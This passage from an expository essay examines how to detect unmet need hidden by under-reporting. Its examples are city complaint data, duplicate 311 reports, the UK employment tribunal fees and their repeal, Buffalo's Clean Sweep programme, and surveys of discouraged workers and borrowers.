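In the fitted model, a is about 8% per heating season when everything else is at the city average. The chance that the city hears about a heating failure is then 21% in a building with three homes and 80% in one with 20. A lack of calls is therefore stronger evidence against a heating problem in the larger building. Under the model, an average building has an 18% chance of a heating problem in any season. If nobody calls, that chance drops to 4% for the building with 20 homes but only to 15% for the one with three.

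The second method covers buildings where somebody called. Boxer and colleagues used the dates of the calls and the city's response to estimate how long each problem lasted. They then grouped buildings that were similar in size and in how long their problems lasted, and ranked them by calls per home per day.

Both methods pointed to under-reporting in neighbourhoods with more elderly people, more households with children, and more people who spoke an Asian language and little English. One small area of Staten Island had three residential buildings with 265 homes in total, all reserved for elderly people. The buildings had features that usually go with heating problems, but their residents made only 12 calls over eight heating seasons.

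The results for other groups are harder to interpret. Neighbourhoods with more Spanish speakers who knew little English seemed more likely than average to report a problem by the first method and less likely by the second. Boxer and colleagues think the first result mostly reflects the large buildings in those neighbourhoods, where somebody is almost bound to call. Neighbourhoods with higher rents also seemed to under-report, but tenants there may have asked their landlords, who fixed the boiler before anyone called the city. The city's count would not include those requests.

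The first method also depends heavily on the assumption that building characteristics explain heating failures and neighbourhood characteristics explain readiness to complain. If landlords neglect buildings in poorer areas more than the buildings' age would suggest, the model will wrongly attribute the extra complaints to a greater readiness to complain. Boxer and colleagues found high reporting rates in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, and they caution that this may reflect more frequent and more serious heating failures. The study can help the city decide where to send inspectors, but it can't replace inspections because nobody has checked its estimates against the temperature in a random sample of homes.

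### Estimating the reporting rate from duplicate reports

Reports alone can't separate rare problems from unreported ones. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) also raises this benchmark problem, for reports of harm to particular groups of people. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023) point out in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* that nobody can solve it without further assumptions.

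Liu and colleagues found a way to estimate how quickly people report some problems without a separate measure of need. They used duplicate reports, which many cities already keep but most researchers discard. When three people report the same fallen tree, the city usually records that the reports belong together. The first report shows that the tree is down, so researchers can use the later ones to estimate how quickly people report a fallen tree.

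In their model, new problems of a given type appear at an average rate Λ. As before, λ is the reporting rate, measured here in reports per day about an existing problem. T is the time until someone fixes the problem or the city stops logging reports about it. Reports arrive independently. The average wait for the first report is 1/λ, so at 0.1 reports a day, the average wait is ten days.

The city never sees Λ. If every problem lasts equally long, the city learns of new ones at the rate

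Λ(1 − e^(−λT)).

(If T varies, the average of e^(−λT) replaces that term.) More years of data would make the estimate of this rate more precise but wouldn't separate Λ from λ, which is why Liu and colleagues' impossibility result holds for data without duplicates.

With duplicates, the simplest estimate of the reporting rate is

λ = (total number of later reports) / (total time observed after the first reports).

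The first report doesn't count towards the total, because a problem enters the records only when someone reports it. Counting starts at that report and stops when the city inspects the problem or orders work on it, or after 100 days if neither has happened. Liu and colleagues chose the limit because an old problem may have gone away without the city knowing.

Suppose inspectors visit three fallen trees 4, 10 and 6 days after each was first reported, and by then people have reported the trees one, three and zero more times. That makes four later reports in a total of 20 days, or 0.2 a day. At that rate, it takes five days on average for somebody to report a fallen tree.

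The observation period can end early because of reports already received, for example if inspectors hurry to a tree that many people have called about. But its end must not depend on reports still to come. If researchers ended it at the last report, they would leave out the days without reports that followed and overestimate the rate. Liu and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which the true rate was 2. Their estimate was about 2.0, but ending the period at the last report gave between 8.6 and 9.0. Counting reported problems and ignoring duplicates gave 1.2 to 6.0, depending on how many problems there were.

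The invented numbers below illustrate how the method could distinguish two districts that look the same in the usual statistics. The example assumes that a fallen tree stays where it is for 30 days if nobody reports it.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen trees with at least one report | 100 | 100 |
| Later reports | 150 | 30 |
| Total time observed after first reports | 1,500 days | 1,500 days |
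| Reporting rate | 0.1 a day | 0.02 a day |
| Average wait for a first report | 10 days | 50 days |
| Chance that anyone reports a tree within 30 days | 95% | 45% |
| Estimated number of fallen trees | 105 | 222 |

District B has more than twice as many fallen trees. But the last two rows depend on the assumed 30 days, which can't be inferred from the duplicates. Liu and colleagues mostly stop at the average wait, which doesn't require that assumption.

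An agency could use the same calculation to interpret a decline in reports over time. Suppose District A has 60 reported trees the next year, a drop of 40%. If the reporting rate is still 0.1 a day, fewer trees are falling. If the rate has dropped to 0.02, the 60 reports imply about 133 fallen trees, which is more than the year before. The agency could also check whether outreach, such as the clean-up campaign in Buffalo, New York, makes residents more willing to report. But λ covers only the reports that reach the agency's records. If residents start telling their local councillor instead, λ will fall even though they are just as willing to complain.

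### Street trees, fire hydrants and a tropical storm

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, made between June 2017 and June 2020. They estimated how the reporting rate varied with the type and seriousness of the problem and with the neighbourhood. The parks department gave them anonymised caller details so they could remove repeat calls by the same person, which don't show how readily other people report.

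People reported dangerous trees at about 3.3 times the rate at which they reported illegal tree damage. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated wait for a first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For roots damaging a pavement or sewer, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Slow inspections and repairs widened the gap between the boroughs. In Manhattan, the city dealt with the most dangerous problems within about two days of their occurrence, compared with 14 days in Queens.

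Neighbourhoods with more graduates, higher incomes and more white residents reported problems faster, but each difference was modest when considered separately. A one-standard-deviation increase in the white share of the population was associated with a reporting rate about 6% higher.

People were, if anything, slightly slower to report problems in neighbourhoods with more reported problems per tree. A researcher who took a high count as a sign of willing reporters would therefore have ranked the neighbourhoods wrongly. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), on the automatic sorting of New York's complaints, recommends correcting for reporting rates before anything else. Otherwise, a system that allocates attention in proportion to complaints would pass over the neighbourhoods that complain least.

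In Chicago, Liu and colleagues analysed 949,352 requests about streets and water from March 2019 to July 2022. Urgent problems again had the highest reporting rates, with open fire hydrants at the top, and rates varied widely between neighbourhoods. As in New York, people in denser areas reported faster and people in areas with more Black residents reported more slowly. Some other social patterns differed between the two cities, so it isn't safe to apply one city's corrections to another.

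Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York around midday on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Because the storm had caused most of the new damage, Liu and colleagues knew roughly when each problem had begun and could measure how long people took to report it. They used these delays to test the predictions of a model fitted to data from before the storm.

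Across 30 groups of incidents sorted by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88. For single incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore good at estimating how long people usually take to report a certain kind of problem in a certain place, but poor at predicting when someone will report a particular tree. The predictions were slightly too long, perhaps because the city had asked residents to report storm damage.

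The New York results call for some caution because the main version of the model treats some problems as able to attract only one report, such as when an official has marked the tree as already reported. The model puts about two-thirds of problems in this group, so most of the information about reporting rates comes from the remaining third. Liu and colleagues got similar results when they left this feature out, which is reassuring. The data are also limited because the parks department links duplicate reports only for problems it inspects, and it inspected 63% of requests.

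### Private problems and silent places

The duplicate method works for fallen trees and potholes because many strangers pass them. Liu and colleagues say that it doesn't easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in an apartment or a case of food poisoning, because the few people who could report them are likely to talk to one another first. Many other reports and appeals that agencies count have a similar limit. Only one household has reason to report its leaking kitchen tap, and only one person can appeal against losing their own benefits. A landlord with falling repair requests could use duplicates for a broken lift or a dark stairwell, but not for most problems inside tenants' homes.

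Duplicates can't help either when nobody in a neighbourhood ever reports a fallen tree, because there are no reports to count. Liu and colleagues' map still shows a reporting rate for places with very few reports, because their model also uses information from neighbouring areas. That is sensible if people in those areas behave similarly, but the estimate could be badly wrong for a housing estate whose residents have given up on asking the city for help while people in the surrounding streets have not. To find such places, a city needs a measure that doesn't depend on reports, such as inspections of randomly chosen streets or, less reliably, predictions from the condition of the buildings.

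No benchmark shows why people are silent. The call-to-shot ratio falls in the same way whether people fear the police, think them useless or are so used to gunfire that they no longer think of calling. Grittner and Johnson come closest to identifying a reason. They found that a programme that raised the risk of deportation reduced complaints, and that union protection removed this effect. Ang and colleagues needed a survey to learn about motives, and it could only include people who recognised that they had been victims of a crime. Surveys can also fail as benchmarks when people are used to poor conditions, which has long been a concern about self-reported illness in India.

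A doctor could have examined the women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh and established that they were malnourished without relying on their complaints. Comparing the number of malnourished women with the number of requests to the local government would have shown a very low rate of requests. But the rate would have been equally low whether the women had wanted better all along, as Baber argues, or had stopped seeing a lack, as Nussbaum argues.

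## What happens when asking becomes harder or easier

A sudden change in how hard it is to ask can give some idea of why people are silent, which a benchmark doesn't show. If an office starts charging for complaints and their number collapses within weeks, the underlying problems are unlikely to have vanished at the same time. If the office later drops the charge and the complaints return, people presumably still wanted what they had stopped asking for. Both changes happened at Britain's employment tribunals, which began charging fees in 2013 and stopped in 2017.

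### Fees for employment claims

Employment tribunals decide disputes between workers and employers, most of which can't go to any other court. The tribunals charged nothing until 29 July 2013. From then on, a single claimant had to pay £390 to take a simple "type A" claim, such as one for unpaid wages, as far as a hearing. A more complex "type B" claim, such as one for unfair dismissal or discrimination, cost £1,200, with £250 due at the start and £950 before the hearing. The government wanted users to bear some of the tribunals' costs, and hoped the fees would encourage earlier settlements and put off people with weak claims.

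*R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court judgment that ended the fees, gives the best account of what followed. In a 2012 impact assessment, officials assumed that claims would fall by between 1% and 5% for every £100 of fee, or at most about 20% for a type A claim and 60% for a type B claim. Claims actually fell by 66% to 70% and stayed at that lower level. Type A claims fell by more than type B claims, although their fees were a third as high.

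The size of the fall depends on which claims are counted. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, reports 195,570 claims in the last year before fees and 94,606 in the third year after, a drop of 52%. But that total includes group claims, and a few large ones against a single employer can change it a lot. Claims by individual workers fell from 53,844 to 18,480 in the first year, then to 17,123 and 16,895 in the next two.

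Need may also have fallen a little. The Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017), which the judgment quotes, estimated that an improving economy would have reduced individual claims by about 8%, to roughly 49,500 a year. That is nearly three times as many as the tribunals received. So by January 2017 even the ministry accepted that the fees had caused most of the fall, though people still disagreed about which claims had gone and why.

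### The claims that remained

The share of successful claims was consistently lower after July 2013, though it should have risen if the fees had mainly put off people with weak cases. The government accepted that it had no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Let s₀ be the success rate before the fees, s₁ the rate afterwards, and r the share of claims that remain. If the fees changed nothing except which claims went ahead, the success rate of the missing claims would have been

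(s₀ − r × s₁) / (1 − r).

Whenever s₁ is lower than s₀, this comes out higher than s₀, so the missing claims were stronger than average.

The fees may still have deterred weak claims, because some kinds of claim are easier to win than others. In the invented example below, the fees deter weaker claims of both kinds, but the overall success rate still falls because most of the easy wages claims disappear.

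| | Wages claims (won) | Discrimination claims (won) | All claims (won) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fees | 100 (70) | 100 (20) | 200 (90) | 45% |
| After fees | 20 (15) | 50 (12) | 70 (27) | 39% |

Even here, 63 of the 130 missing claims, or 48%, would have succeeded. The formula gives the same answer.

The main doubt about this test is that the fees may also have changed how cases ended. Some employers apparently put off negotiating until they saw whether the claimant would pay the fee. Tribunals also had to dismiss a claim if the claimant neither paid the hearing fee nor applied for help with it. If the statistics count those dismissals as failures, the success rate would fall however strong the claims were.

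The change in the size of awards is harder to explain away. In 2012/13, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards of less than £3,000, but by 2015/16 only 8% did. The share below £5,000 fell from 52% to 19%, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760. The UK Supreme Court reports similar changes for unfair dismissal and every other kind of discrimination claim. Employers are very unlikely to have suddenly stopped minor discrimination while continuing the serious kind.

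A claimant who did the sums would have dropped the small claims first. Suppose a claim is worth W, the fee is F, the chance of winning is p, and the chance that the employer then pays in full is q. If a paid award includes the fee, going ahead makes financial sense only when

p × q × (W + F) > F.

Shortly before the fees came in, a government study found that only 49% of successful claimants received the full amount, even after trying to enforce the award. With q at 0.49 and a 60% chance of winning, a type A claim has to be worth about £940 to justify the fee, and a type B claim about £2,900. Counting part payments would lower both figures somewhat. The median award for unlawful deductions from wages in 2013 was £900, so on these assumptions more than half of such claims would not have been worth the fee.

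This also explains why the lower fee was the stronger deterrent. The fee mattered in proportion to the money at stake, which tends to be small in type A claims. Employment judges reported that claims for unpaid wages and holiday pay had fallen especially sharply, as had claims where no money was at stake, such as those over rest breaks.

A fall in need doesn't easily explain this pattern. A stronger economy might well reduce the number of disputes, but there is no obvious reason it would remove mainly the small ones. Aspiration suppression doesn't fit well either, because people are unlikely to have stopped caring about their rights only when the fee exceeded what they could win.

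### Conciliation and the people who gave up

The government's main alternative explanation was that people had switched from tribunals to conciliation. Heald (2017), the minister for courts and justice, told Parliament that "record numbers" of people had tried to resolve disputes through one or the other, with more than 92,000 disputes in 2015–16, though this was a record only for the period since the fees began. Eurofound calls it misleading to treat the growing use of Acas, the public conciliation service, as a success, because the reforms had made it compulsory to approach Acas before making a claim.

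In the summary of its review, the Ministry of Justice said that more people were using Acas than had previously used voluntary conciliation and tribunals combined. Compulsory conciliation makes the two periods hard to compare, but the ministry's figures show no sign that workplace disputes had become rare.

If conciliation had been replacing tribunals, settlements should also have increased. Acas settled 33% of tribunal claims in each of the two years before the fees, 8% in 2014/15 and 31% in 2015/16. The ministry instead cited the share of all disputes taken to Acas or a tribunal in which people contacted Acas but never made a claim. This share rose from 22% in 2012/13 to 80% in 2015/16, but it includes everyone who gave up after failing to settle. According to Eurofound, this group made up about 53,000 of the 83,000 people who sought conciliation in a year.

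A 2015 survey for Acas asked such people why they had gone no further. The reason they gave most often was the fees. More than two-thirds of those who gave it said they could not afford to pay, while others said that the fee was more than they were willing to pay or as much as they were owed. From this survey and other records, the ministry estimated that about 8,000 people in 2014/15 hadn't claimed because they couldn't afford to. Ford (2018), in *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law*, gives the ministry's broader estimate that fees of any amount, affordable or not, stopped about 14,000 people a year. (Ford was a barrister for the Equality and Human Rights Commission in the case.)

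That is much less than the number of missing claims. After allowing for the economy, individual claims were still about 33,000 a year lower than before the fees. Some of those disputes presumably ended in a settlement. Another explanation, from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), was that the survey covered only people who had contacted Acas, which left out anyone who looked up the fees and gave up at once.

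### Discouraged or prevented

The government replied that the fees had "discouraged" people from claiming but that there was "no conclusive evidence" that they had prevented anyone. People who told Acas they couldn't afford the fees might have meant that they preferred to spend the money on something else, or might not have known that they could get help. Claimants with low incomes and savings could apply for a reduction, and the Lord Chancellor, the minister in charge of the courts, could waive the fee in exceptional circumstances. Nobody gave evidence in the case that they personally had been unable to pay.

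UNISON, a large trade union, challenged the fees and lost three times. In its first case, the judges thought the challenge premature and the evidence too weak. In the second, they held that the fees would be unlawful only if claimants were clearly unable to pay them. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2015. Lord Justice Underhill accepted that the fees had put off a very large number of people, but he could not safely infer from the decline that any of them had been unable to pay, since they might all have chosen not to. To decide whether they could have paid, the court would need evidence about the finances of typical claimants.

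A fall in claims, however large, doesn't by itself show whether the missing claimants were poor or merely unwilling.

The seven judges of the UK Supreme Court nevertheless ruled unanimously for UNISON in July 2017. They had newer figures than the lower courts and applied a different test. The union had to show only a real risk that people would be unable to get justice, not that the fees had stopped a particular person. The judges thought the fall in claims was so sharp and lasting that a significant number of people must have found the fees unaffordable. Workers don't choose to need a tribunal the way shoppers choose a product, so the judges saw the fall as more than a change in consumer behaviour.

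They also rejected the government's idea of what people could afford. Even on the government's figures, one of UNISON's hypothetical claimants, a single mother working full-time as a university secretary, would have had to give up all spending on clothes, personal goods and social life for two months to pay for a type A claim. A type B claim would have taken three and a half months, longer than the usual three-month time limit for making a claim. Officials had expected 77% of claimants to get at least some help with fees, but by 2016 only about 29% did, and in one year the Lord Chancellor's power to waive fees was used only 31 times.

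Finally, the judges held that a fee can prevent a claim even if the claimant can afford it, because no sensible person would pay £390 to pursue £500 unless they were almost certain to win and be paid.

Whether people were unable or unwilling to pay was central to the legal case, but it matters less for interpreting the number of claims. Someone who couldn't afford £390 and someone who wouldn't risk £390 to recover £500 were both discouraged from claiming, and both still had a grievance.

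### The return of claims after July 2017

Tribunals stopped charging within hours of the ruling. Individual claims then rose quickly.

| Period | Individual claims per quarter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Year before fees | just under 13,500 | Eurofound |
| Later years with fees | about 4,200 | Legal Action |
| July to September 2017 | 7,042 | Legal Action |
| April to June 2018 | 10,996 | New Law Journal |

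The figures in Legal Action, a magazine for lawyers and advisers, include most of July 2017, when people still had to pay fees. Ford leaves July out and finds that claims in August and September were almost exactly double the average for the previous year. According to New Law Journal's *Claims have risen since fees ended* (2018), the ministry said the later rise was "most likely due to" the end of the fees. By the spring of 2018, the number of claims had recovered about three-quarters of its earlier fall.

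Small claims, which the fees had made least worthwhile, returned fastest. Claims for unlawful deductions from wages rose from 549 in July to 2,926 in August, then fell to 2,027 in September, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Unlawful Deductions From Wages Claims Have Resurfaced* (2017).

The rebound also helps to settle the argument about conciliation. If Acas had been resolving most of the disputes that used to reach tribunals, ending the fees should have made little difference, because Acas was still conciliating disputes after July 2017. Instead, demand for Acas rose by 20% over two months, its chairman, Sir Brendan Barber, reported, according to the Morning Star's *Employment tribunal cases rise in the months following the end of unlawful fees*. This supports the TUC's argument that some people had not bothered to contact Acas while a claim cost money.

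A rise in claims doesn't prove that the claims were well founded. Out-Law News' *Slight increase in employment tribunal claims after fee repeal* reports that tribunals accepted 109,685 claims in the year to March 2018, up from 88,476, but made awards in only 536 unfair dismissal cases, down from 586. Awards most likely fell because many of the new claims had not yet reached a hearing, though some weak claims had probably come back too.

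### Whether people had stopped wanting redress

Workers in general clearly still wanted redress. Wages claims rose fivefold in a month, which could hardly have happened if four years of fees had taught workers to see unpaid wages as normal.

The evidence is weaker for any particular person. Because of the three-month time limit, most people who claimed in August 2017 must have had recent disputes, so they were mostly not the people who had given up in 2014. The tribunal's figures would be the same whether someone who let £400 in wages go in 2014 stayed angry until the ruling or forgot about it by Christmas.

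The fees also lasted only four years. Most workers in 2017 had held jobs when tribunals were free, and unions and advice charities had kept telling people about their rights. If the fees had lasted 40 years, claims might have recovered much more slowly. A fast rebound is good evidence of discouragement, but a slow or absent one is only weak evidence of suppression. People might have stopped wanting redress, but they might also not have heard that the fee had gone, or might have had no adviser left to help them.

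A rebound also includes only the people whom that barrier had stopped. Workers who kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs would have done so before, during and after the fees. The better economy could explain some of the quarter of claims that hadn't returned by mid-2018, and successful conciliation could explain others. Some workers may have lowered their expectations, but the figures contain no evidence of this.

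Claims may also have overshot, because news of the ruling probably reminded people that tribunals existed. The longer after the end of the fees a rise comes, the less it has to do with them. Ollivent (2026), in *Employment tribunal claims*, reports that many kinds of claim had doubled within the past year, almost nine years after the fees ended. The 2017 rise is convincing evidence of the fees' effect mainly because it came within weeks and was largest among the claims that the fees had hit hardest.

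### Clean Sweep in Buffalo

Harder asking can hide problems, so a place can look worse once asking becomes easier. Buffalo's clean-up campaign, Clean Sweep, may have had this effect. One day a week from April to October, it sends staff from more than ten city departments to two or three blocks in a poor neighbourhood. Crews clear rubbish, remove graffiti and board up empty houses, while others go door to door with information about services, including the 311 line. Police officers introduce themselves and explain how to report crime anonymously.

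Dickens, Greifer and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of a place-based intervention on resident reporting of crime*, compared properties that had received a Clean Sweep with others that were eligible but had not. Their data covered 11 of the years from 2009 to 2021, and began with 157,336 records, each for one property in one year. The two groups were very different, so the researchers discarded records until what remained was similar. They measured similarity by the energy distance,

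2E|Z − V| − E|Z − Z′| − E|V − V′|,

where Z and Z′ are random properties from the first group, V and V′ are random properties from the second, |Z − V| is how far apart two properties are in their recorded characteristics, and E is the average. The result is zero if the groups have exactly the same mix of properties. At each step, the researchers dropped the record whose removal brought the groups closest together. They ended with 77,955 records, including two unswept properties for each swept one.

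The table gives the number of properties per 1,000 with at least one incident or request in the following five and a half months.

| | Swept | Not swept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug crime | 10.9 | 7.7 | 42% higher |
| 311 requests about blight | 66.4 | 61.0 | 9% higher |
| Violent crime | 6.7 | 6.6 | not significant |
| Property crime | 33.5 | 36.1 | not significant |
| All police incidents | 96.5 | 97.8 | not significant |
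| All 311 requests | 205.0 | 201.9 | not significant |

Blight here means visible neglect such as dumped rubbish, graffiti and broken pavements. The 9% applies only to requests about such problems, and there was no clear rise in 311 requests as a whole. Both differences are small in absolute terms, at less than one extra property with a drug incident and about one extra with a blight request in a typical sweep of 200 properties. Dickens and colleagues made 16 comparisons over two periods. The 42% difference is too large to put down to luck, but with that many comparisons the 9% difference could be due to chance.

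In *The Impact of City-Led Neighborhood Action on the Coproduction of Neighborhood Quality*, Robb, Uribe and colleagues (2025) argue that residents were reporting more, and that crime and blight had not become worse. They held 21 interviews with city staff and focus groups with 16 residents. One police officer described a resident who had pointed out a drug operation during a sweep, on a street where people had been too afraid to call. A city employee had met people who had never heard of 311 and now used it often. Some residents were unimpressed, and one said a single day "doesn't change mindset".

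This interpretation is quite persuasive for blight, because requests rose even though the city had just cleaned these streets and there was probably less to complain about. But some of the extra requests may have come from the programme itself. Although the researchers left out the first five days, when staff were still entering requests for residents, their blight category includes the code that Buffalo's 311 system uses for Clean Sweep.

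The case is much weaker for drugs. The police data combine 911 calls with incidents that officers recorded themselves. The officer in the interview passed the tip to investigators, and any arrest they later made would count as a drug incident even though nobody had called 911. The data also give the incident's location, not the caller's. So the 42% could reflect braver residents, more police attention or both.

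The swept streets may also have already had more drug dealing. City staff inspected possible areas in person and talked to residents before choosing where to go, and the researchers' data can't fully capture what the staff learned. Violent and property crime didn't rise, which is some evidence against a general decline, but drug dealing can increase without a rise in either. The researchers had planned a randomised trial, which would have dealt with this problem, but cancelled it because of limited statistical power and the pandemic.

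The Bloomberg Harvard City Leadership Initiative's *When Residents Report* (2025), a summary for city officials, is too confident when it says that the analysis supports a rise in reporting and not in crime, though it gives better advice when it suggests checking with residents and other data before drawing conclusions. Counting only calls from the public and comparing them with a benchmark, as in the call-to-shot ratio, would properly test whether reporting had risen. The *Brooklyn Park Final Report* describes a similar difficulty in evaluating a community policing programme. Working with the police led residents to report more crime, which made it harder to tell whether the programme had prevented any.

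If reporting did rise in Buffalo, it is hard to tell why, because a sweep changes too many things at once. People learn about 311, find officers less intimidating and see that the city can respond. One resident thought the effect lasted because "people now see that it can be improved". That sounds more like a change in what people think is possible than asking becoming easier, and is a little like what Nussbaum reported from Andhra Pradesh. But it is one resident's opinion, and the people who came to the focus groups may have been unusually active in their neighbourhoods.

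### Slow repairs and reports to the police

The response to one request may also affect whether people make a different kind of request. Cheng and Liu (2018), in *Service Cynicism*, argue that people judge government as a whole, so someone let down by one agency becomes less willing to deal with another. They tested this with data on 311 calls and criminal complaints in New York's police precincts from 2004 to 2012. The time the city took to deal with 311 requests, such as those about potholes and noise, predicted how likely residents were to report misdemeanours (less serious crimes).

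If they are right, the police could receive fewer reports because another department was slow to mend the roads. A police chief who looked only at how officers had treated the public would miss the reason. A landlord might likewise receive fewer complaints because tenants had given up on the council.

Other explanations are possible, because precincts with slow repairs may differ from others in many ways. Hamel and Holliday (2024), in *Unequal Responsiveness in City Service Delivery*, analysed 42 million 311 calls and found that poor and non-white neighbourhoods tend to ask for services that take cities more time and resources. Slow responses may therefore partly reflect what residents need, which may be related to local crime levels and how residents feel about the police. Precinct-level figures also can't show that the people who waited for a repair were the ones who later didn't report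 a crime. Zanger-Tishler, Sampson and colleagues (2025), in *Reconceptualizing the Relationship between Legal Cynicism and Contacting the Police*, make a similar criticism of most research on cynicism and calling the police. They add that this research tends to confuse cynicism about the law itself with doubts about whether the police are effective or legitimate.

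## Surveys of people who did not ask, apply or leave

To learn about people who stayed silent, researchers can take a random sample of everyone who might have had a problem and ask each person whether they had it, whether they did anything about it and, if not, why. The crime victim survey that Ang and colleagues used worked this way, but the Acas survey started with people who had already contacted Acas.

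Suppose a landlord interviews 500 randomly chosen tenants about the past year.

| Answer | Tenants | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing needed repair | 300 | No need, or none they noticed |
| Asked the landlord | 80 | A recorded request |
| Asked the city or someone else instead | 30 | Help sought elsewhere |
| Didn't ask because nothing would happen | 40 | No hope |
| Didn't ask because it would take too long | 20 | Cost |
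| Didn't ask because the landlord might evict them | 15 | Fear |
| Didn't know whom to ask | 15 | Ignorance |

In this invented example, 200 tenants needed a repair and 110 of them asked somebody, so the asking rate is 55%. The landlord recorded 80 of those 110 requests, or 73%. If requests fell, the landlord could repeat the survey to see which of these figures had changed. The results would also help the landlord decide what to do, since a leaflet with a phone number would help the last group but not the tenants who fear eviction. With only 200 tenants in need, the estimated asking rate could easily be seven percentage points too high or too low, and the figures for each reason are even less precise.

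### Discouraged workers

To count the unemployed, US government interviewers contact a sample of about 60,000 households every month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes in an explainer that some people think the government counts benefit claims instead, which would leave out anyone who didn't claim. Under the definitions in the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026), people without a job generally count as unemployed only if they are available for work and have tried to find some in the past four weeks. The rest are "not in the labor force".

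Since 1967 the interviewers have also asked people in this last group whether they want a job. The National Longitudinal Surveys' *Questionnaire Public Report* (2012), from another American survey that covers labour-force status, has the wording "Do you currently want a job, either full or part time?" Those who want one are asked whether they are available, whether they have searched in the past 12 months, and the "main reason you were not looking for work during the last 4 weeks". Voxdash's *what is the main reason you were not looking for work* reproduces this last question with its list of answers.

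The Bureau classes people as discouraged workers if they are available for work, have searched in the past year, and give poor prospects as their reason for not looking now. The qualifying reasons are that they believe there is no work for them, couldn't find any, lack the schooling or training, or face discrimination, such as from employers who think them too old. The Bureau puts people who cite reasons such as child care, ill health or transport problems in a different category.

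In October 2026, 105 million people were outside the labour force, and about 99 million of them didn't want a job. Of the 6.0 million who did, 1.6 million were available and had searched in the past year, and 448,000 of those were discouraged. The 6.0 million are nearly as many as the 7.1 million officially unemployed, so the amount of hidden need depends heavily on whether it includes everyone who says they want a job.

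*Persons outside the labor force who want a job* (Castillo, 1998) explains that an official commission in 1979 found the definition of discouraged workers too subjective, and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics added requirements about availability and past job searches in 1994. The number of people counted as discouraged workers fell by roughly half because the definition had changed, not because people had become more hopeful.

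Under the 12-month rule, someone who stops looking for work and never starts again drops out of the count after a year, even if they still want a job and still think the search is hopeless. The number of discouraged workers can therefore fall because people have been discouraged for more than a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 651,000 discouraged workers in November 2025 and about 200,000 fewer in October 2026. That drop is larger than the roughly 150,000 the bureau requires for a statistically significant change. Some of the people who left the count probably found work or began looking again, but others may have passed the 12-month limit or stopped wanting a job.

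Castillo could follow people over time because the interviewers return to the same homes a year later. The table shows what had happened by 1995 to people who were discouraged or unemployed in 1994.

| Situation in 1995 | Discouraged in 1994 | Unemployed in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 27% | 53% |
| Unemployed | 17% | 19% |
| Outside the labour force, wanted a job | 19% | 9% |
| Outside the labour force, didn't want a job | 36% | 19% |

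More than a third of the discouraged workers no longer wanted a job, about twice the share among the unemployed. This is what one would expect if long discouragement wears away the wish to work. But Castillo suggests that some may have gone back to school, taken on child care or retired. Others may have exaggerated their wish to work in 1994, because wanting to work is the socially acceptable answer. The follow-up also missed people who had moved house. It shows that the wish to work often disappears within a year, but it does not show why.

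A falling unemployment rate does not show that people have found work either. In November 2026 the rate fell to 4.0% although the number of jobs shrank by 6,000, because about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The economist Carl Weinberg called the report "awesomely strong" and said that most people who want to work already have jobs. That is true, but it is less reassuring given that 6.0 million people in October wanted a job and weren't counted as unemployed, though most of them had not searched in the past year or were not available. The monthly drop in the labour force is also small for this survey, since the Bureau says employment has to change by about 650,000 to be statistically significant.

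### Discouraged borrowers

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys consumers about credit every four months. It defines discouraged borrowers as people who said they needed credit but didn't apply because they didn't expect approval (Fortune, 2025). They made up 8.5% of respondents in February 2025, the highest share since the survey began in 2013.

The share then fell to 7.2% in June and rose to 8% in October, compared with 6.6% in October 2024, according to EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward*. Application rates for most kinds of credit were stable between June and October, so a bank tracking only its applications would have had no reason to suspect that more people were holding back.

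In October 2025, 41.4% of the survey's respondents had applied for some kind of credit in the past year. Lenders had rejected 24.8% of these applicants, or about 10% of all respondents. By comparison, 8% of all respondents had needed credit but not applied because they expected to be refused.

It is unclear whether lenders would have refused these people. Some may have judged their chances correctly and avoided a wasted application, while others may have been too pessimistic. The rejection rate had dropped to 15.9% by February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Credit Applications Hit 3-Year Peak as Banks Slash Rejection Rates*, so someone who had given up in the autumn might have been approved in the new year.

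The application rate for credit rose to 44.4% in February, and by June it was at its highest since October 2021, according to the New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey*. People had also become less pessimistic about their chances of getting each type of credit. Some discouraged borrowers may have been coming back, but much of the rise may just mean that more people wanted to borrow. PYMNTS reports that demand had grown most among people with good or very good credit scores, who had the least reason to be discouraged. The New York Fed's summary for June gives application and rejection rates but not the share of discouraged borrowers, which would help to settle the question.

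### Applying again after a rejection

People often expect a refusal because they have had one before. Raina Brands and Isabel Fernandez-Mateo studied this among senior executives in *Leaning Out* (2017), using a survey, an experiment and the records of a British executive search firm. Both men and women were less willing to be considered by a company that had rejected them, but the effect was more than one and a half times as strong among women. Brands and Fernandez-Mateo argue that women, as a small minority at that level, put more weight on whether the company had treated them fairly and were more likely to take a rejection as a sign that they didn't belong.

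Even a modest difference could matter, because almost everyone who competes for top jobs gets rejected repeatedly. Suppose each rejection puts off 10% of the men who are still willing to try and 15% of the women. After four rejections, 66% of the men would still be willing, but only 52% of the women. A company that looked at its list of candidates might conclude that women were less interested in top jobs, even though its own earlier rejections had helped to produce the gap.

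These women may still have been ambitious. Someone who won't reapply to a company that rejected her may be applying to its competitors, which would be channel switching. To distinguish this from lost ambition, a researcher would have to ask about her other applications and whether she still wants an executive post.

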